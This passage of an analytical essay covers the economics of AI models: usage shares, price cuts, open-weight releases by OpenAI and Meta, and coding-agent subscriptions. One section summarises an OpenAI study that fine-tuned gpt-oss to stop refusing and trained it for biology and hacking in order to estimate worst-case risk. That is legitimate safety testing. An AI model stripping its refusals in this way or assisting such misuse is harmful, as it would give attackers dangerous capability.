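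Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. At the blended prices in the table, a million tokens cost $11.20 on Fable 5.2 and about 20 cents on V4.1 Flash, so DeepSeek would have to process about 57 tokens for every one of Anthropic's to earn as much. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a market in which closed models do high-value tasks and open models do large volumes of cheaper work.

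Mozilla's survey with SlashData, which covers developers beyond OpenRouter, found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla promotes open models, although that last result is unfavorable to them. The more serious limitation is that the survey counts developers rather than their spending, so someone who tries a free model on a laptop counts as much as someone whose company spends millions on Claude.

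Company revenue suggests the opposite of what token counts do. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, most of it added since May 2025. Epoch AI's figures showed that China's leading AI firms earn only a fraction of what the American labs do. But comparing developers' revenue understates the revenue a closed lab may lose to open models. A customer that replaces Claude with GLM-5.3 can pay a host such as Fireworks or run the model on its own machines, and GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, may earn nothing.

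### Lost revenue or new use?

R1 took little business from the leading closed model on OpenRouter. In February 2025, a month after R1's release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in 83% of the marketplace's paid revenue, and Anthropic never changed the model's price. The model then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely exaggerated, but the OpenRouter figures support the general point.

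Fradkin's study of the same months offers some evidence that new models mainly increase total use. He tracked daily traffic on OpenRouter around three releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from its own predecessor, with no obvious effect on DeepSeek or GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without a visible drop in use of the models Fradkin chose as likely competitors. Popular coding and chat applications also used several models side by side, so adopting one did not mean giving up another.

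However, all three of those models were closed, and OpenRouter was growing fast, from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. New traffic there could have come from people who had previously bought directly from OpenAI or Google, so the growth may reflect sales lost elsewhere.

The longer record that Zhang and colleagues collected shows much more switching. A frontier model lost half its share of OpenRouter revenue within about twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, as developers replaced one model with another inside the same applications. These companies included closed labs, so the figure doesn't measure losses to open models.

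A falling share also need not mean falling revenue. OpenRouter's paid market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the drop would have been 67% to 78%.

The evidence for 2025 therefore fits better with open models adding new use than with their taking revenue from closed labs. By mid-2026, open models were good enough for much of the coding work that closed labs sell, and they had taken over most of the high-volume traffic on OpenRouter. Some of that traffic would probably have gone to closed labs' cheaper models otherwise. Anthropic's growth makes large losses at the top of the market unlikely, though its revenue might have grown even faster without open competitors.

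If OpenAI cut Luna's price by 90% partly to keep customers from moving to DeepSeek, it gave up revenue on every customer who stayed, and traffic figures don't show that loss.

### What a price cut costs the lab

If OpenAI had charged 20% less while GPT-5 was its flagship and usage had stayed the same, its revenue would have dropped from about $6 billion to $4.8 billion and its gross profit from about $2 billion to $0.8 billion, a 60% drop. To get back to $2 billion in gross profit, OpenAI would have had to sell two and a half times as much usage.

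Demand on OpenRouter doesn't seem to respond nearly that strongly. *State of AI* reports that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 20% cut would increase use by about 17%. Both figures probably understate the effect of price, because they come mainly from comparing different models, and expensive models may be better in ways that benchmarks don't capture. Zhang and colleagues also point out that no profit-maximising seller would set prices where demand responded as weakly as their estimate implies. Even so, 17% is far below the 150% increase that OpenAI would have needed.

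Lower computing costs make a price cut easier to afford. Tunguz wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI had cut its inference costs by 50%. In the same example, that would reduce the inference bill from $4 billion to $2 billion, and a 20% price cut would leave a gross profit of $2.8 billion instead of $4 billion. The price cut would still cost OpenAI $1.2 billion, as before, which is about a quarter of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5.

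A price cut can still be the better choice if many customers would otherwise leave. The figures here assume that the lower price would keep all of them, and that without the cut the lab would save the inference cost of those who left. At the original costs, the 20% cut pays only if OpenAI would otherwise lose more than 60% of its sales. Once inference costs have halved, the threshold drops to 30%, because each sale is more profitable. Efficiency gains therefore give a lab the means to cut prices and a stronger reason to do so, as long as competitors would otherwise take its customers.

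The threat from open models is greatest for simple, high-volume work, which many of them can do. This may be why OpenAI cut Luna's price so much further than Astra's. But a lab that offers cheaper models risks its own customers switching to them from its more expensive ones. A company that finds GPT-6 Sol good enough for work it had been giving to GPT-6.2 Astra pays OpenAI a quarter as much for the same number of tokens.

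## OpenAI's and Meta's own open-weight releases

A closed lab takes a bigger risk by releasing a model's weights than by adding a cheap paid model, because customers who switch to the free model may pay the lab nothing. OpenAI released open weights in August 2025, and Meta resumed doing so a year later. Both companies kept a stronger model for sale.

### gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. It fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Both are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

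OpenAI gave away models that performed nearly as well as some it had recently charged for. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model then on sale, on core reasoning benchmarks, and gpt-oss-20b gave similar results to o3-mini, which OpenAI had launched only six months earlier. The open models competed less with OpenAI's flagship, since o3 was stronger than either of them and GPT-5 arrived the same month. They also handled only text, and OpenAI advised developers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform to keep using the API.

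OpenAI said it wanted to reach poorer countries and small organisations that lack the budget or flexibility to adopt closed models. It also wanted American models to spread, and it wanted to help safety researchers, who can read the open models' written reasoning in full.

OpenAI's early partners suggest that it also had a commercial reason to release gpt-oss. AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake tried out uses such as running the models on their own premises to keep data secure. A company that can't send its data to an outside server won't buy access through an API, so OpenAI loses no sale when that company downloads gpt-oss. If the company would otherwise have chosen Qwen or DeepSeek, OpenAI gains a user who may later buy one of its other products. OpenAI made the models compatible with its Responses API, the interface to its paid models, so developers can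 move from the free models to paid ones, or from paid to free, with few changes to their code.

### Testing the worst case

Developers usually measure an open model's safety by how often it refuses harmful requests, which reveals little when anyone can retrain the model. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imitated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

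They first trained the model to stop refusing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, and rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version practised searching the web and answering expert questions, including some that required finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

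The main comparison was with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also ran the biology tests on three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

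The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web access. It fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

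Training for hacking made little difference. The model scored below o3 throughout, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too soon on a promising approach. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger model did not reach High in either field even after this training.

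The comparison with other open models is unfair to gpt-oss, because nobody gave its competitors the same malicious training. If someone had, gpt-oss would probably have looked like a smaller advance. The study may also underestimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. That filtering seems to have offered little protection anyway. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, which had learned from the full amount. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, but OpenAI's own staff ran the study, which informed the company's decision to release gpt-oss.

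OpenAI argued that the model was not dangerous enough by itself to withhold, and that it added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI published. The second claim becomes easier to make whenever another developer publishes a strong model. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

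The first claim becomes harder to make over time. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. A successor to gpt-oss that kept pace with OpenAI's paid models would probably fail the standard gpt-oss met.

### What became of gpt-oss

Nobody can count how much people use a model on their own machines. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one person may download a file ten times and another may serve a thousand colleagues from a single copy. But gpt-oss was widely available, with support from Amazon, Microsoft and about a dozen other platforms at launch. Microsoft also brought the smaller model to Windows.

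Gpt-oss did not lead on OpenRouter. According to Mozilla, only one open-weight model from outside China was among the ten most used there in August 2026, so OpenAI's two models held at most one of those places.

A year after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used it to measure the speed of its own inference chip, and reported the first results in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Because the model's weights are public, anyone with a competing chip can run the same model and compare.

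In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a written safety policy. Every product on OpenAI's release list from 22 September to 4 November 2026 was hosted, including GPT-6 Sol and an image generator. By then the competition to publish the best American open-weight model was between other companies. Meta claimed the title in October, and Amazon took it in December with Ergo.

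### Meta's changes of course

Meta had made open weights popular with its Llama models, which it launched in February 2023. Nolan (2026) observed in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over the tools other developers built, but competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. In 2025, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, previously head of the data company Scale AI. The group's first model, Muse Spark, was closed.

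| Date | Model | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama | Published | Meta's own |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | None for weights |
| Early August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch | None for weights |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No decision at launch | None for weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | None for weights |
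| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published | Muse Model License |

Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though the model did not lead the field. It did well on some health and image benchmarks but fell short at coding and agent work, according to *Life After Llama*. On launch day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

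Meta kept that promise with Muse Glimmer but gave up little in doing so. It distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark. Compressed, Glimmer takes up about 18 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on its Intelligence Index, three fewer than Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B, according to Latent Space's *Muse Glimmer and Spark*. Glimmer was good at using tools but relatively prone to stating falsehoods.

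Meta released the larger model nine weeks later. It had renamed the model Muse Spark Open, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced it under its old name. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Seven platforms offered access on the first day, and two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, linked together, can run it. The licence is less permissive than Glimmer's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" pay nothing, which implies that some must pay or negotiate.

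By October, Meta had two newer models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Wang now explicitly said that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of safety and capability. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that five weeks earlier Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for other labs to train more advanced models and not release them.

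### Commoditising the complement

Two products are complements if people use them together, as they do printers and ink. When ink becomes cheaper, printing costs less and people are willing to buy more printers. A printer maker therefore gains if ink becomes a commodity, a product that many sellers offer at close to cost. The strategy of trying to bring this about is usually called "commoditise your complement", and the software writer Joel Spolsky popularised it in 2002.

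To see who gains when the model becomes a commodity, suppose a company has $1 million a year to spend on AI work. Each unit of work costs $6 in computing, and the developer of a paid model adds a $4 margin.

| | Paid model | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit of work | $10 | $6 |
| Units the company can buy | 100,000 | About 167,000 |
| Spending on computing | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's margin | $400,000 | $0 |

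The free model moves $400,000 from the model developer to the companies that supply computing. Nvidia, whose chips do most of that computing, collects part of the money even if the customer runs Kimi K3 instead of Nvidia's own Nemotron. Publishing Nemotron makes it more likely that good free models exist and run well on Nvidia's chips. The example assumes the customer has more work for AI to do. If the customer needed only 100,000 units, it would keep the savings and Nvidia would gain nothing.

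Most of Anthropic's business falls in the last row of the table. It buys computing power and sells access to its models, so it would benefit from cheap chips, but publishing the weights of its flagship model would commoditise the product it sells.

Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give up the $400,000 more easily than Anthropic can. The benefit to Meta is less clear. It already owns the Muse models behind its assistant on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and publishing the weights doesn't make them cheaper to train. Meta probably gains indirectly, because outside programmers improve the software that runs the models, and low prices leave OpenAI and Google with less money for assistants that compete for people's attention. *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, argues that Meta can "box in" the leading labs because it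 doesn't depend on selling models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models from advertising.

This explains why Meta can afford to publish a model, but not why it kept Muse Spark closed in April, when its advertising business was just as strong. Meta now sells models too, which better explains the changes. The discounts listed in DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* imply a standard price for Muse Spark 1.2 of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta train on their requests and the model's answers pay $0.10 and $0.20. A company that runs the open weights on its own machines gives Meta neither the money nor the data. Meta therefore has a reason to limit commercial use of Muse Spark Open and to keep Muse Wonder closed.

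### Google and Anthropic

Google treats open models as a second product line. It sells Gemini and publishes Gemma, which it builds from the same research. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 is about one-ninetieth the size of Kimi K3. It competes with models such as Muse Glimmer, which outperformed it in Meta's own benchmark comparison. A customer can run Gemma offline or on confidential documents, but still has to pay for Gemini when a job is too hard for a small model.

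Google limits the size of the models it gives away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta has also used delay, publishing Muse Spark 1.2 only once it had newer models to sell. A lab that waits until its lead is over gives up only the smaller profit margin it would have earned afterward. Waiting protects less revenue if a competitor has already published a better model, because much of that later margin is then gone too.

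Google is also less exposed than a company that sells only models, because it rents out computing and designs its own chips. It can earn money when someone runs Gemma, or even Qwen, on its cloud.

Anthropic has published no weights for Claude. Constellation Research predicted in August 2026 that Anthropic would end up "dragged kicking and screaming" into some open-weight release. By then, the company was under no revenue pressure to make one. Its sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 without any free model to attract developers, so an open line is not necessary for growth. Those figures don't measure how many organisations chose another company's model because they wanted one on their own servers.

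Anthropic would also give up more control than most labs by releasing open weights, because it decides who may use its strongest models and could not do so with a model people had downloaded.

### Gains and losses from giving a model away

A lab loses fewer sales by releasing an open-weight model when good ones are already available. Suppose 20 of every 100 customers for a lab's small paid model would switch to the lab's own free one. If no other free model is good enough, the lab loses all 20 by releasing it. If 15 of them were about to leave for Qwen anyway, the lab loses only five more, and the other 15 stay with its software. This may help explain why OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in six years, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had released strong reasoning models.

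The lab mostly gains goodwill and influence, which are hard to value. The software engineer Osmani described how many developers felt a loss when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, because Meta had done more than anyone to make open weights mainstream. Many of them welcomed Glimmer in August. But a developer who likes Meta can still run Qwen, and switching between two free models takes little effort. Meta's experience with Llama suggests that influence over developers doesn't produce revenue by itself.

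Labs may also benefit from the EU's AI Act, which exempts developers of free and open models from some paperwork. As Constantin explains, the exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, so it favours publishing a weaker model and keeping the strongest closed. A licence with commercial limits, like that of Muse Spark Open, might not qualify as free and open.

An open release also helps competitors. They can fine-tune gpt-oss and sell the result, and they can study the model's full written reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users of its hosted models. A more restrictive licence lets the lab charge such companies but makes the model less attractive to the developers whose goodwill it wants.

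A lab can't undo an open-weight release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for that reason, but OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss shows that such training may do little to stop a skilled attacker. If so, the main protection is that the model isn't capable enough to do severe harm.

A lab would therefore follow much the same policy whether it was motivated by safety or profit, publishing a weaker model and keeping its best one closed. Wang gave both capability and safety as reasons for keeping Meta's strongest models closed, and the pattern of releases cannot show which matters more. Clearer evidence would be a lab withholding a dangerous model that had no commercial value, or publishing its best model because tests had found it safe.

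The policy also limits what these releases can achieve against Chinese competitors. According to Constantin, Wang wants most of the world to run American open models. Yet Meta's strongest open model was weaker than its paid models at release, and it was the leading American open model for less than seven weeks before Amazon released Ergo. Even Ergo was almost twice as far behind the best closed models in time as Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro was, so a developer choosing on capability alone would still pick the Chinese model.

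## Selling the model with a coding agent

Developers can easily swap one free model for another, but changing the product they work in all day takes more effort. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore sell their models with coding agents, which let a model read, write and run code over many steps. Anthropic made its agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, and OpenAI sells a similar one called Codex. Each company includes its agent in its chatbot subscription.

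### What a subscriber gets

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to the customer's computer. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the harness sends the model the request and some of the code. The model replies with a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the bug is fixed or the agent stops. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) notes that a person might send a chatbot a few hundred prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests.

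Subscribers can run Claude Code in a terminal, where they type commands, or inside a code editor. The editors include Cursor, which has its own agent, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*. Coding and chatting draw on the same allowance. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 with five times Pro's usage, and Ultra at $200 with ten times Pro's weekly usage. Pro customers pay extra for Fable, while Max customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. The plans also include memory across conversations and connectors, which link Claude to a customer's other apps and files.

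OpenAI includes its coding agent, Codex, in its ChatGPT plans. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that from December 2026, paying customers have a single token allowance for ChatGPT, Codex and Work, a tool for office tasks such as making presentations. Someone who subscribed for the chatbot can try Codex without buying anything else, though heavy coding leaves less of the allowance for other uses.

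### A bundling example

If a good open-weight model and a basic open coding agent are both free, customers will pay a lab only for what its own model and agent add to the free ones. Suppose two buyers each value the model's advantage at $20 and the agent's advantage at $20. The lab then gains nothing by bundling, because it earns $80 whether it sells the two products separately for $20 each or together for $40.

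Bundling helps when buyers have different needs. In this invented example, the web developer could manage with the free model but wants the better tool, and the security engineer has harder problems and cares more about the model.

| Buyer | Model's advantage | Tool's advantage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Web developer | $10 | $30 | $40 |

If the lab sells the products separately, its best price for each is $30. The engineer buys the model, the web developer buys the tool, and the lab earns $60. At $10 each, both people would buy both products, but the lab would earn only $40. If the lab instead sells the two products as a $40 bundle, both people buy it and the lab earns $80.

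A better open-weight model reduces this gain. If the closed model's advantage halves, to $15 for the engineer and $5 for the web developer, the lab earns $45 by selling the model and the tool separately. The bundle is then worth $25 to the engineer and $35 to the web developer, so the lab earns the most, $50, by charging $25 and selling to both. Bundling now adds $5 instead of $20. Once the model has no advantage left, the lab earns $30 from the tool whether it bundles or not.

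Nalebuff (2004) argued in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* that bundling can also make it harder for a competitor with only one product to enter the market. He considered this a more important reason to bundle than the extra revenue from buyers with different tastes, which he found to be small by comparison. In the earlier example, two buyers value each product at $20. If the lab wants to keep a newcomer with an equally good tool or model from charging more than $15, and it sells its products separately, it has to cut both prices to $15 and earns $30 per buyer. If it sells them as a bundle, it can charge $35. The bundle is worth $40 to each buyer, so buying it leaves them $5 ahead, and a newcomer with one product must still charge less than $15 to win them over. The lab earns $5 more per buyer with the same protection against entry.

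This argument applies better to a company that sells a coding tool than to an open-weight developer. A newcomer that expects low prices may stay out of the market, but Moonshot AI has already published K3. Customers can also combine one company's free model with another's free agent, so neither company has to build the whole rival bundle.

The calculation so far also leaves out the cost of running the model. If that cost is $20 per user, the lab keeps $40 whether it sells the model and agent separately and serves only the engineer, or bundles them and serves two people. At any higher cost, it earns less by bundling. A flat-rate coding plan is therefore risky if subscribers use it heavily.

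### What heavy use costs

Subscribers can get far more use than the same money would buy at API prices. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks until each plan reached its weekly limit. Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* reports that a $200 ChatGPT plan provided about $14,000 of use a month and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000.

Other measurements differ. In *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)*, Dobrushskiy tracked 80 coding tasks on Claude in early 2026. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) uses data from 27 weekly allowances on the $20 ChatGPT plan and multiplies by 20, the ratio OpenAI advertises, to estimate the allowance on the $200 plan. The table converts their weekly figures to monthly ones.

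| $200 plan | Source | Full monthly use at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, early 2026 | Dobrushskiy | About $4,800 |
| Claude, June 2026 | SemiAnalysis | About $8,000 |
| Claude, September 2026 | FinOps LLM | About $8,100 |
| ChatGPT, June 2026 | SemiAnalysis | About $14,000 |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | FinOps LLM | About $5,800, projected |

By October, SemiAnalysis had reversed its ranking, and *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) put Anthropic's plans far ahead. But valuing plans at API prices can mislead, because the same amount of work was worth fewer dollars after OpenAI moved Codex from GPT-5.5 to a cheaper model in August. FinOps LLM cites tests in which GPT-6 Sol finished a job for roughly a quarter to a third of what Claude cost. It concludes that the $200 ChatGPT plan completed about 2.4 times as many coding tasks as Claude's,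 assuming OpenAI's weekly limit grows with the price.

API prices also include the lab's profit margin. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI starts to lose money on its $200 plan when a customer uses 5.7% of the allowance, and Anthropic does at about 10%. Both thresholds equal roughly $800 of use at API prices, which implies that serving a customer costs about a quarter of the API price. Alderson estimates closer to a tenth, because independent hosts charge about that much for open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5. He assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 is a similar size, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. At these rates, a customer who used a Claude plan's full $8,000 allowance would pay $200 a month and cost Anthropic between $800 and $2,000.

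Few customers do this. Alderson cites Anthropic's figure that the average Claude Code developer uses about $6 a day, or $180 a month, at API prices. Serving that developer would cost $18 to $45 a month, so Anthropic would make a large profit on a $200 plan and roughly break even or lose money on a $20 plan. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in only about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but have a large effect on its margins.

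They think the discount can still pay for itself as marketing. Large companies don't get the discount. In August 2026, Anthropic charged them $20 per seat plus all usage at API rates, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*. A programmer who learns Claude Code on a cheap personal plan and then asks for it at work may bring Anthropic a customer who pays full price.

### Anthropic's limits on other companies' tools

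Some developers wanted the cheap tokens that came with a Claude subscription without having to use Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with many models, let them log in with their subscription. It identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic repeatedly changed its rules on such tools in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
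|---|---|
| 9 January | Blocked Claude subscriptions in OpenCode and similar tools |
| 17–20 February | Wrote the restriction into its consumer terms |
| 4 April | Stopped covering use through OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and other outside harnesses |
| 13 May | Announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, to start on 15 June |
| 15 June | Paused that plan |
| 7 October | Added API credits to its more expensive plans |

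In January, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar gave technical instability as the main reason for the block. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the company had also automatically banned some subscribers, and had lifted the bans it knew of. In April, Anthropic instead blamed a shortage of capacity. It told customers that outside tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for it separately, which The Next Web (2026) said could raise their costs as much as 50-fold. The Decoder reported that Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

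The capacity argument is plausible, because an agent that runs all night uses much more of an allowance than a person does. But each plan already had a limit, and a subscriber who reaches it in Claude Code also costs Anthropic a lot. Anthropic could have saved computing power by lowering the limit for everyone. Restricting only outside tools saved computing power and also kept subscribers in Anthropic's own product, so we can't tell from the policy alone which aim mattered more.

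The May plan would have allowed outside tools again but ended most of the discount. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, said its users would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their subscription, to spend at API prices. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that the $200 credit would have bought one-fortieth of what the same subscription provided in Claude Code. Angry customers accused Anthropic of "gaslighting", and some said they were moving to Codex.

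Outside apps have continued to draw on subscription limits since the pause, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The October credits are also $100 and $200 a month, but customers get them on top of their normal allowance. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* specifies that customers can spend the credits on building their own software with Claude, but not in ordinary Claude Code sessions. Anthropic still forbids other developers from offering a Claude login in their apps or sending requests through their users' plans. OpenCode removed its Claude login in March. Its creator, Dax Raad, said his team had tried to persuade Anthropic to support developer choice "but they sent lawyers", AI Productivity reported.

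OpenAI took the opposite approach. Soon after the January block, it worked with OpenCode so that people could use their ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans in the tool. In May, it offered new business customers two months of free Codex. When Anthropic caused confusion about its own plans, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, promised that Codex would stay in the free and $20 plans. Willison commented that Anthropic had handed OpenAI a marketing opportunity "on a plate". Codex was the challenger, so OpenAI could gain more customers from outside tools than it could lose. In February, Google took an approach closer to Anthropic's and restricted Gemini subscribers who used OpenClaw, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*.

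OpenAI has also had trouble with flat-rate plans. In September it announced that it would halve the usage limit on its $200 plan from 30 October and add a $500 plan (Constantin, 2026, *A new renaissance of creativity*). After customers objected, OpenAI dropped the cut on the day it was due and doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, according to *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026).

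### What keeps customers

A model often works better in a harness that its developer has refined alongside it. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their coding and agent benchmarks but was not better to use. They attribute this to Anthropic's work on its harness at a time when Codex was still crude. A programmer who switches from Claude to K3 in another tool loses Anthropic's harness as well as its model.

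Price also discourages people from keeping several tools. Willison argued in July 2025 that most professional programmers could justify one $200 subscription but not two, so they tend to keep the first one they choose. Tunguz mentions the effort of changing tools, workflows and prompts. But a monthly plan commits a customer for only a month, and the customer's most valuable material is the code, which is in their own files, where any agent can read it. Moving a chatbot's memory is also easier than it sounds. Anthropic's website has a page for importing memory to Claude, and a competitor could build a similar page for importing memory from Claude.

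Large companies probably find it harder to switch coding agents. Anthropic's enterprise plan has audit logs, access controls, and a version for health data covered by US privacy law. A company that has approved Claude Code on these terms has to repeat the review before it lets another agent read its code. Enterprise customers pay API rates, so the lab earns most from the customers likely to be slowest to switch.

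There is little evidence on how often subscribers switch. *AI编程工具竞争加剧* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites CostHawk data on 100 developers who use coding agents heavily. Claude Code accounted for 88.9% of their tokens, and 96 of them used it, but only 56% used it alone. The token share exaggerates Claude Code's lead, because Claude Code used about three times as many tokens as Codex on the same tasks. If the other tools all used as few tokens as Codex, adjusting for this would reduce Claude Code's share to about 73%. Usage limits were the main reason people moved to Codex, according to Huxiu.

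Small differences in allowances seem to matter a lot to these customers. Anand, who pays $20 a month for each service, gets about $35 of API use from Claude and $400 from Codex, and uses Codex more, mostly because it is cheaper. Megalaa and colleagues partly credit OpenAI's early resets of everyone's limits for a surge in Codex use. They say this forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts several times. Anthropic would have had less reason to do so if its customers had been locked in.

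Most of this switching is between closed labs. It shows that customers can leave Claude Code, but a subscriber who moves to Codex still gets a heavily discounted plan from a leading lab. Moving to an open-weight model means giving up the subscription discount. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that companies are turning to Chinese and open models as their AI bills rise, which suggests that the bundle is less effective at keeping customers once they pay by the token.

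### Cursor's model and the open agents

Cursor showed that a company can build a competing bundle from someone else's open weights. Its code editor became popular using Claude, and Amplifying cites a report that Cursor at one point accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. With Claude Code, Anthropic went from being Cursor's main supplier to also being its competitor. In January 2026, Cursor began an internal push to develop its own models.

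When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March, users noticed references to Kimi in it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed Composer 2 had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. In a statement that Willison quoted, Moonshot AI congratulated the company and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through a commercial partnership with Fireworks.

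Cursor trained the next version, Composer 2.5, specifically for coding with an agent. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and second on cost per task. It cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. Open weights therefore let a toolmaker copy one of the closed labs' main advantages, which is having models that fit their own coding agents.

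Few toolmakers could afford to do the same. Cursor had about 700 employees and trained its model on computers belonging to SpaceX, which later bought the company. Alderson notes that even with its own model, Cursor had to keep offering Claude because many of its users wanted it.

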